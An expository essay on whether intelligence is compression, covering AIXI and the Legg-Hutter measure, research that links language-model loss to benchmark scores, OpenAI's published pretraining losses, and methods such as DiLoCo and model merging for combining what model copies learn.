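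Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to work as a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians use the tests they have. Practical substitutes for *K* also exist. The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, uses a computable measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. It rates "a, d, g, j" at 9 and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" at 12. The second sequence alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g, so the next letter is g. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the full score into a practical test. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being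 given the rules.

This reply saves the definition but doesn't make it a practical guide to building AI. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains, and the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. But we can still compare two real systems without knowing the shortest description, by checking which system found the shorter one.

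AIXI also can't model a world that contains another AIXI, because it models only computable environments and AIXI itself isn't computable. This limitation matters for a world full of copies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the framework to agents that are part of their environment and may meet others like themselves.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to *K* and a fixed number of mistakes to Solomonoff's predictor, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such bound. They designed a machine that gives a large weight to one peculiar world, which looks normal while the agent follows a certain policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than some small amount by doing so. It never gets evidence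 against the punishment, because the peculiar world and the normal one look identical to an agent that follows the policy. If the policy is to predict only every third binary digit correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

The choice of reference machine can also distort the Legg-Hutter score. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score as close to the maximum as one likes under some reference machine, and AIXI can score close to the minimum under others. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

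Dismissing these machines as contrived would require a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, which nobody has found. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for very capable agents, but a short translator between two machines doesn't guarantee this. If AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. More exploration would help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. However, an agent that tries everything will also try things it expects to be disastrous. The objection is much more serious for the theory of action than for the theory of compression, because a predictor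 sees the next digit whatever it guessed and so can recover from a bad starting point, while an agent sees only the results of what it did.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no computable predictor is nearly as simple and nearly as good as Solomonoff's. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is wrong every time, yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, since a program for it needs only the predictor and an instruction to flip each answer. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n*. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor because it isn't computable, so no program can generate the sequence that would defeat it. Legg also showed that once *n* exceeds perhaps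 1,000 bits, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor can learn all these sequences.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the sequences that simple predictors fail to learn are extraordinarily hard to generate. Legg proved that one small program eventually learns every sequence whose first *n* digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. But it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for an enormous number of steps, which no real computer could do. A real system has to rely on prior knowledge instead. This is compatible with the compression view, because short code can train a complex network, with the complexity coming from the training data. The need for prior knowledge also supports Hinton's emphasis on how much a system knows, though a theorem about worst cases doesn't establish how much knowledge any practical task requires.

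### Objections to the idea itself

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its designers built in and how much experience it has had. He thinks tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because developers can make a system good at a known task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. If two models compressed tomorrow's news equally well, but one had trained on a thousand times as much text, a test based on file size would rank them equal. Chollet would call the one trained on less text more intelligent. By this standard, a child who learns more from an hour's experience than a chatbot does could be more intelligent, even if the chatbot has far more knowledge.

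Legg and Hutter had already responded to earlier definitions of intelligence based on efficiency. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument about efficient use of hardware, but Chollet is concerned with efficient use of experience, where their views are closer than they seem. The Legg-Hutter score already favours agents that learn quickly, since a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. An online code that begins with random weights is likewise longer for a slow learner, because text it predicts badly takes more bits to encode. Chollet's objection applies fully only when researchers test a finished model with fixed weights and don't count its training, as in most compression tests of language models.

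Lossless compression also uses bits on details that don't matter. In a recording of a phone call, a model that predicts the hum on the line slightly better might save 1,000 bits, while a model that guesses the one decisive word might save 10, so the first model would produce the smaller file. Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case, a complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent could keep learning to predict it forever without earning any more reward. They also observe that much of what a young child knows about getting around in the world would be of little use for compressing an encyclopedia.

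Part of this problem disappears when researchers compare models. Every good model needs about the same number of bits to encode pure noise, so differences in file size come from regularities that one model found and another missed. If a system may face any task, it's also impossible to predict which regularities will be useful. But a regularity can be real and still be useless, like the hum. A network trained only to reduce its loss will use its limited number of weights to capture whatever saves the most bits, whether or not anyone cares about it.

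*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay submitted to the forum LessWrong in June 2026, raises a more basic difficulty. It argues that people can compress only what they already have, whereas much intelligent work consists of deciding what to describe or creating something new. The site automatically rejected the essay because AI had been used to polish the writing. When two women claimed the same child, King Solomon had only their conflicting testimony, and compressing it would not have revealed the mother. His proposal to cut the child in two produced new evidence. The young Carl Friedrich Gauss, asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100, saw that they form fifty pairs that each add up to 101. The essay treats this too as the invention of a new problem, and the short formula as only a trace of that achievement.

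The Gauss example is weak. The pairing trick gives a short program for every sum of this kind, and Solomonoff's method already includes every program, so a search for short descriptions would cover it. The essay also points out that nobody thinks a crystal is intelligent, even though its structure has a very short description, but this confuses having a short description with finding one. Solomon's judgment is a stronger example because it was an experiment, and in AIXI the planner chooses the experiments. The essay makes the same point about AIXI's two parts, and it accepts that modelling a given system is compression, so its disagreement with Hutter is narrower than its title suggests. People choose what a language model compresses when they assemble its training text. The model's loss can measure how well it has learned the patterns in that text, but not how well it would choose what to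 investigate.

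## Whether better compression goes with greater ability in language models

If Hinton's argument is right, models that compress text better should also be better at tasks that require thought. Researchers can test this by counting the bits a model needs to encode text it has never seen, then giving the same model a set of exams. Among models that have only been pretrained, better compression correlates very closely with higher exam scores. The correlation is weaker among finished models, which developers have also trained with reinforcement learning and taught to reason at length before answering.

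### Thirty-one models and twelve tests

The standard evidence is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024), which tested 31 publicly available models with 1.3 billion to 72 billion weights. All were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. For each of three areas of ability, the researchers chose several tests and a large body of text from June to October 2023. This was the newest text they could get, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

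| Area | Text to compress | Tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 5, including quiz questions | −0.935 |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python | 3, including short programming tasks | −0.937 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | 4, including school word problems | −0.953 |

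A program called a tokenizer splits a language model's text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, so the loss per token isn't comparable between families. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens produces fewer of them per page, but each is harder to predict. Huang and colleagues therefore measured bits per character, which is the code length of the whole text in bits divided by its number of characters. They also gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, because models predict better with more context and none of the tests needed more than that.

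A correlation of −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as bits per character fell. Across all three areas, the correlation was −0.93, and a typical model's average score was 3.1 percentage points off the line. Rewording the questions can change a score by about that much. Squaring the correlation for mathematics gives 0.91, so a straight line accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the variation in mathematics scores between models.

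The result depends on how well the compressed text matches the test. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with how well the models compressed ordinary web pages, the correlation weakened to −0.62. For word problems that models solve by writing a short Python program, the correlation was −0.73 with compression of Python code, −0.79 with compression of mathematics papers, and −0.93 with compression of a mixture of the two. So a model can be good at compressing one kind of text and mediocre at another, and its abilities follow the same pattern. In *Information Capacity* (2025), Yuan, Shao and Li ranked 11 series of open models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use. Meta's Llama 3 came third on English PDF files and last on Chinese web pages.

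### Why the correlation doesn't show cause

A company with more chips, cleaner data and better engineers will probably produce a model that both compresses text better and scores higher on tests. Compression and test scores could therefore rise together even if neither caused the other. The 31 models are also not fully independent cases, since many are different sizes of the same design, trained on much the same data.

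Part of the correlation comes from the way the tests work. For MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Huang and colleagues showed each model the question without the options and counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the test itself measures prediction. A model that gives high probability to correct sentences about chemistry will need fewer bits to encode a chemistry textbook and will also pick more of the right answers. The agreement is therefore less surprising than it would be between two unrelated measurements, though someone who thinks intelligence is compression would expect the two to be related in this way.

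Test scores can also rise without a matching gain in compression. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models did better in mathematics than their compression predicted, and further checks suggested that their training data included some of the test questions. Huang and colleagues left these models out when they calculated the correlation for mathematics. Yuan and colleagues found a clearer case in Seed-OSS, whose developers released two versions of the base model, one trained partly on artificial examples of instructions and answers and one trained without them. The version trained with the examples scored higher on some tests but compressed ordinary text very slightly worse.

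Du et al. (2024) come closer to showing what compression contributes. They found that a language model's loss predicted its scores on 12 sets of test questions, regardless of the model's size or how much data it was trained on. Size and data therefore seem to matter mainly through their effect on loss. A small model trained long enough to match a larger one's loss should do about as well.

Du et al. also found that scores on some tasks stay at the level of random guessing until the loss falls below a threshold. Huang and colleagues tested only well-trained models and warned that the linear relationship they found might not hold for models that had not yet acquired the abilities being tested. Compression can therefore improve steadily for a long time without any visible gain on a difficult task.

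### OpenAI publishes its losses

The models in these experiments are now old and weak. Much stronger evidence appeared on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) describes most methods in modern AI as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He also reports the losses, which AI companies usually keep secret, of 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onwards. These were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the models' training.

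Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI calculates its losses with natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 1.44 bits. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7.

Differences in loss as small as these can reflect large gains in understanding. Since loss is a code length, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means only that the compressed code would be 23 per cent shorter. But loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a computer program are either easy to guess or arbitrary, like the name of a variable. Suppose a model can predict one token in a thousand only by following a difficult argument. If it learns to follow the argument, and so raises the probability of that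 token from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, its loss falls by just 0.004.

This also explains why we can't tell from a loss figure which abilities a model has. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. People learned the loss at which models began to do original mathematics only after one had done it.

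Two days after OpenAI released the figures, the evaluation organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham (2026). They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses over time, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI hadn't released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

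The acceleration may come from OpenAI catching up, in which case it might not continue. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

Whatever its cause, the break offers a rough test of the compression view. OpenAI's models became much better compressors within months, and at about the same time they became better at mathematics than ever before, as the view predicts. However, Raschka notes that reinforcement learning got most of the attention in 2025 and 2026, so better compression can't explain all of the progress in mathematics.

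### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI's chart gives the loss per token, but the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can distort the comparison. In figures from Yuan and colleagues, the base version of GLM-4, a Chinese model with 9 billion weights, needed 7 per cent more bits per token than Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on the same mixture of texts. But GLM-4's tokens were 6 per cent longer, so the two models' bits per character differed by only about 1 per cent. If OpenAI's newer tokenizer makes longer tokens and the company didn't correct for this, its chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

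OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports both points but doubts that Ord is right. Huang and colleagues found that larger samples of text strengthened the correlation between compression and test scores, up to about 3 million characters. A small sample is less of a problem for comparing OpenAI's models with one another, since they all had to predict the same code and an unusually hard passage would have raised every model's loss.

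Another criticism is that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they might have improved more at predicting code than at anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the perplexity of open models, whose weights anyone can download, on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which suggests that the extra code isn't a serious distortion.

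Even allowing for these doubts, the chart shows that loss barely changed for nearly three years. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. The change of tokenizer may explain part of the flat stretch, but the models' abilities rose far too much for that to be the whole explanation.

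### Equal losses, unequal abilities

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not account for reinforcement learning. To show how much this leaves out, he compares the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

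| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, a skill OpenAI developed with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer directly. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so the 15.5-point difference in their scores must come from what happened after pretraining. GPT-4.5 compresses better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

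The table also partly supports the compression view. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which reasons at length, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Better pretraining thus still brought a sizeable gain, but two models are far too few to estimate how much the score rises for a given drop in loss.

The losses of different companies can't be compared directly, because each company tests its models on its own code, so Kaplan compares only the slopes of the curves. He also warns that developers could change the measured loss by arranging the training or formatting the test text differently. They would have a reason to keep it high if companies agreed to limits based partly on loss, as Pachocki wants. A high loss doesn't guarantee that a model is weak. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be arbitrarily capable but would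 have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter.

### What reinforcement learning and reasoning add

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If 30 per cent of the people who post an answer to a problem give the same wrong answer and the rest are right, the best possible predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 30 per cent and needs 0.88 bits on average to encode each posted answer. A model that solves the problem and gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent needs about 2 bits, so it compresses the text less well despite being better at mathematics.

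Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the right answer, since only right answers earn a high score. One would therefore expect it to make models worse at compressing ordinary text, and Yuan and colleagues found that it does. In the series they compared, the finished models were more useful than the base models they were made from, but worse at predicting plain text and therefore at compressing it. The loss was greater in recent models with more elaborate reinforcement learning. This rules out the claim that any gain in ability must improve compression, but it is consistent with the theory of ideal agents, in which AIXI needs a goal and a planner as well as a compressor.

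A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. When it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it can read them back and build on them, so it can do much more computation on a hard question. The usual measurement of loss doesn't capture this benefit, because the model has to predict each token of an existing text immediately. Pachocki accepts that long reasoning of this kind doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

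A defender of the compression view could reply that this is a fault of the measurement. If a compressor were allowed to reason before each prediction, a model like o1 could work out the answer to a mathematics problem before reaching it in the text, then encode that answer in a fraction of a bit. The receiver could decode it by running the same reasoning. Such a compressor would be extremely slow, but its compression rate would reflect at least some of the ability that pretraining loss misses. Kaplan's figures are therefore stronger evidence against pretraining loss as a measure of intelligence than against the idea that intelligence is compression.

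It's hard to tell how much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning within the same few months, when capabilities also began to improve faster. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, reinforcement learning brings large gains on the kinds of task it covers and much smaller gains elsewhere, whereas a lower pretraining loss tends to help with all kinds of task.

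### How much compression accounts for

Ivanov made the most direct estimate, in November 2026. He took 19 open models that reason before answering, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. For each one he measured the loss of the base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then looked up the finished model's score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale, and fitted the equation

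score = *a* + *b* × (loss of the base model) + *c* × (release date).

The yearly improvement among models whose base versions compress equally well, *c*, was 6.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvement at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast (interval 35 to 75 per cent). The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code.

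The equation can't establish that better compression produced the other 48 per cent. It adds the contributions of pretraining and later training as separate amounts, but a better base model may benefit more from reinforcement learning, in which case some of the progress is due to both. The release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including training data chosen to raise test scores. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a limit on loss made them put all their effort into later training.

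With those reservations, compression accounts for most of the differences in measured ability among pretrained models and for roughly half of the recent improvement in fully trained models. The other half also depends partly on compression, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model use it. This fits the evidence for open models, though it understates what a system can discover by practising on problems whose answers it can check.

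Where each kind of gain is stored matters for Hinton's larger argument. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both change the weights, so one copy can in principle pass on what it gained from either to other copies. A long chain of reasoning doesn't change the weights, so another copy that meets the same problem has to work through it again unless someone saves the result or trains on it.

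## How copies of one model combine what they learn

A model's training changes its weights, so copies of the model can combine what they learned by doing arithmetic on those weights. In gradient sharing, the copies average their gradients after every step and so stay identical. In weight averaging, they train separately for a while and then average their weights. Weight averaging needs far less communication, but it works only if the copies started from the same weights and those weights haven't become too different.

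### Sharing gradients at every step

Developers already use gradient sharing to pretrain large language models, with many copies working side by side in a data centre. Each step goes like this:

1. All the copies hold the same weights.
2. Each copy takes a different batch of text and computes its gradient.
3. The copies send one another their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy multiplies the average by a number called the step size and subtracts the result from its weights.
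5. The copies are identical again and move on to new batches.

They subtract because training programs store a gradient as the direction that would increase the error.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and two copies of the model both start with that weight at 1.0. One copy's batch gives a gradient of 0.4 and the other's gives 0.2, so the average is 0.3. With a step size of 0.5, both copies subtract 0.15 and end at 0.85. A single copy that processed both batches together would also end at 0.85, because the gradient of an average error is the average of the gradients.

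The copies could also update first and average afterwards. One would move to 0.8 and the other to 0.9, which again average to 0.85. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) starts from this equivalence to develop a method for averaging weights. The equivalence holds for one step of the simplest training rule. After that step, the copies compute their next gradients from different weights.

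Neither method gives the same result as training one copy on the batches in turn. That copy would move to 0.8 after the first batch and then, if the second gradient were still 0.2, to 0.7. Averaging halves the effect of each batch, and the effect shrinks further as the number of copies grows.

Developers compensate by taking larger steps when they use more copies. With a step size of 1.0 instead of 0.5, the two copies also reach 0.7. For the simplest training rule, the step size should grow in proportion to the amount of data per step. Most language models are trained with a rule called Adam. For Adam, *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scales the step size with the square root of the amount of data per step, so a thousand times as much data calls for a step size about 32 times as large. Adam provides the rest of the increase by automatically enlarging updates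 when averaging has made the gradients smaller. Larger steps work as long as the gradient changes little over each step, which eventually limits how many copies are useful.

Gradient sharing also needs very fast connections. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated a model with 10 billion weights that takes a step every 0.8 seconds. The links between its copies would have to carry about 105 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing even half the time. All the copies also have to wait for the slowest one, and a single failed chip can stop the whole run.

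Digital systems could send one another the data instead. Genewein and colleagues point out that these systems can store, share and replay everything they have seen and done. But each receiver would have to repeat the training. Genewein and colleagues add that, for decision-making tasks, a record of another system's experience may not contain enough information about cause and effect to learn from.

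### Training apart and then averaging

McMahan and colleagues at Google wanted to train models on phones without collecting people's photos and messages. Phones have slow connections, so sharing a gradient at every step was impractical. In their method, federated averaging, a server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data for many steps and returns the new weights. The server averages them, counting each phone in proportion to the number of examples it holds, and starts another round.

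One experiment treated each of 1,146 speaking roles in Shakespeare as a separate phone and trained a network to predict the next character of a line. To get 54 per cent of the characters right, gradient sharing took 3,906 rounds of communication, while federated averaging took as few as 41. Federated averaging helped less when the researchers sorted images of handwritten digits so that most phones had only two of the digits. Its best setting took 173 rounds, against 483 for gradient sharing, and some settings took more rounds than gradient sharing did. Copies that have learned from very different data can therefore still merge, but they may have to do so more often. In the Shakespeare experiment, very long training between rounds could also make progress stall or reverse.

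Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) adapted the method to language models in *DiLoCo*. They trained eight copies of a model with 150 million weights and merged them only once every 500 steps. At each merge, they averaged the changes in each copy's weights since the last merge and treated the average as if it were a gradient.

They also apply momentum, so each merge continues part of the movement from earlier merges. With a momentum of 0.9, the value Charles and colleagues used, 90 per cent of a movement carries over to the next merge, 81 per cent to the one after, and so on. If nothing later opposed it, the movement would eventually add up to ten times its original size. This can offset much of the dilution from averaging eight copies, and it may help explain why Douillard and colleagues got poor results from plain averaging.

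The table compares their method with three alternatives. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Training method | Data | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the data per step, with gradients shared at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, merged every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

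A single copy that went through all the data in sequence improved the most, but it took eight times as long as eight copies that each learned from an eighth of the data and were then merged. The merged copies achieved 80 per cent of the single copy's improvement. This comparison is the clearest small-scale measurement of the advantage that Hinton describes.

Douillard and colleagues also tested something close to Hinton's picture of copies that each study a different subject. They sorted the training text into eight clusters by content and gave one cluster to each copy. Specialisation did no harm, as the merged model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (the figure in the table), against 15.08 when they divided the text at random. However, no copy specialised for long, since the copies merged 128 times during the run. Merging less often made the model slightly worse, with perplexity 2.9 per cent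 higher when the copies took 1,000 steps between merges instead of 50.

Surprisingly, copies that merged every 500 steps beat copies that shared gradients at every step. Douillard and colleagues tuned the merging procedure and left the other settings alone, which may have favoured their method. Charles and colleagues tuned both methods thoroughly for models of up to 2.4 billion weights, merged the copies every 30 steps, and gave both methods the same total amount of text. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with merging than with gradient sharing.

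| Weights in the model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

Even a single copy does better with the new method. It has no other copies to merge with, so the improvement must come from the periodic momentum step. Dividing the text among more copies usually raises the loss compared with that single copy, but the increase shrinks as models grow, and at 10 billion weights two copies did as well as one.

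### Merging over unreliable connections

DiLoCo's successors reduce the traffic further or remove the need to wait. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) splits the weights into fragments and merges one fragment at a time while training continues. This lowers the peak load on the network, but the copies still have to keep pace with one another.

A Google system from April 2026, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), drops that requirement. Eight copies train at their own speeds, and a central program collects one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, taking each in turn. It waits briefly for slow copies, then averages what has arrived, giving more influence to copies that have processed more text. A model with 5 billion weights, trained this way on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 with gradient sharing. The two methods also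 performed about equally well at 9 billion weights, the largest size tested. The new method loses much less working time when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, it did useful work 88 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for gradient sharing.

The copies in this system are almost never identical, since each has trained further by the time a merged fragment comes back. Hinton's argument assumes identical copies, but close agreement is evidently enough. The averaging does matter. In a test on a smaller model, the researchers let the central program proceed as soon as one copy had reported, so it often had nothing to average. The model's score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7, and a short wait for other copies restored it to 37.0.

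Copies can merge over ordinary internet connections. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on the computers of volunteers, who earned rewards and could join or leave at any time. The copies merged every 30 steps, with up to 20 contributing each time. Each copy sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits each. It saved the changes it left out and added most of their value to the next round's changes, so it eventually sent small but persistent changes too. Including the positions of the selected weights, each message came to about a fifth of a bit per weight in the model. Merging took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training.

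Volunteers might send rubbish or copy someone else's work, a problem that doesn't arise in a company's own data centre. A checking program therefore measured whether each contribution lowered the loss on small samples of text. It also penalised contributions that lowered the loss more on randomly chosen text than on the text assigned to the volunteer.

The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored lower, 80.6 against 84.3. Llama 2 trained on different text, and nearly twice as much of it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of merging. The scores do show that infrequent, heavily compressed merges can produce a competent large model, though one far behind the best of 2026.

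*Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) lists other variants that cut traffic or tolerate failures, and discusses how to schedule merges on machines that are also busy serving users.

### Why the copies need a common starting point

All these methods begin with identical weights. An example with two tiny networks shows why. Both compute *y* = *x*, and each has two hidden units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, applies a function called relu, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Relu turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Together the two units compute relu(*x*) − relu(−*x*), which always equals *x*. If *x* is 3, the units contribute 3 and 0.

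The networks store these units in opposite order:

| | Unit 1: input, output weight | Unit 2: input, output weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | *y* = *x* |
| Network B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | *y* = *x* |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | *y* = 0 |

Both networks work perfectly, but averaging their weights produces a useless network. Even a small step from one towards the other does damage. A quarter of the way from A to B, every weight is half its original size, and the network computes *y* = *x*/4. The average fails because "unit 1" means different things in the two networks. Swapping B's units before averaging would fix this completely.

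According to *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), even a simple network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up with different orderings, even if they learn the same things from the same data.

McMahan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training two networks on separate sets of 600 images of handwritten digits and averaging their weights. When the networks had started from different random weights, the averaged network performed very badly. When they had started from the same random weights, it had a much lower loss on the full collection of images than either network alone. The common starting point only has to ensure that each weight begins with the same role in every copy, so it doesn't have to contain any knowledge.

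Researchers use the loss barrier to measure how well two networks combine. To calculate it, they move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, find the highest loss on the way, and subtract the average loss of the two endpoints. If there is no barrier, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and any weighted average of them works about as well as they do. *Mode Combinability* (2023) traces the first demonstration to 2020 work by Frankle and colleagues on networks with the same initial weights.

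Ainsworth and colleagues tried reordering the units of networks with different starting points before merging them. Their fastest method, which takes seconds to minutes, compares the weights of the two networks, pairs the most similar units, and repeats this layer by layer until the pairing stops improving. They tested wide versions of ResNet, an image-recognition network. When these were trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared, though *Mode Combinability* notes that the networks had to be 16 or 32 times wider than usual. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, reordering reduced the barrier by only 67 per cent.

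Researchers also tested whether reordering units lets networks pool different experience. They trained one network mostly on images from half of 100 categories and another mostly on images from the other half. The merged network had a lower loss across all 100 categories than either original, though it didn't classify more images correctly. It also did worse than a network trained on all the data. Networks can therefore be merged without a common starting point, but this takes extra work and the results are less reliable.

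### Merging specialists

Developers often train copies of one base model to specialize in different subjects, such as mathematics and programming. Because these specialists share a starting point, developers can average their weights without reordering any units. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the shared starting point as perhaps the most critical condition for success. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the technique was common by October 2026, including in the training of released products.

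These specialists may merge only once, after all their training, so they have more time to drift apart than copies in DiLoCo. If one has raised a certain weight by 0.4 and another has lowered it by 0.4, averaging returns the weight to its original value, and each loses the effect of its change. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* calls this cancellation and gives a formula for estimating in advance how much a merge will disturb the base model. At a fixed step size, the estimate grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training text, so training each specialist on four times as much text about doubles the estimated disturbance.

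Training specialists for longer can improve each one but make the merged model worse. In one set of experiments in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image-recognition models averaged 88.4 per cent accuracy on their own tasks after 256 steps of specialised training and 90.0 per cent after 2,048. But with three common merging methods, merging after 256 steps produced models about 3 per cent more accurate than merging after 2,048. The effect was larger for language models.

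Better merging methods can recover much of the loss. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adjusted five specialist models to reduce interference, then merged them. The specialists covered following instructions, programming, mathematics, safety and languages. On a scale where 100 means equal to the specialist in each field, the best merged models averaged 102.9 and 104.6 for two families of models with 8 and 9 billion weights. On average, a single model of ordinary size therefore did at least as well as five specialists, each in its own field, though it could still be worse than the specialist in some fields.

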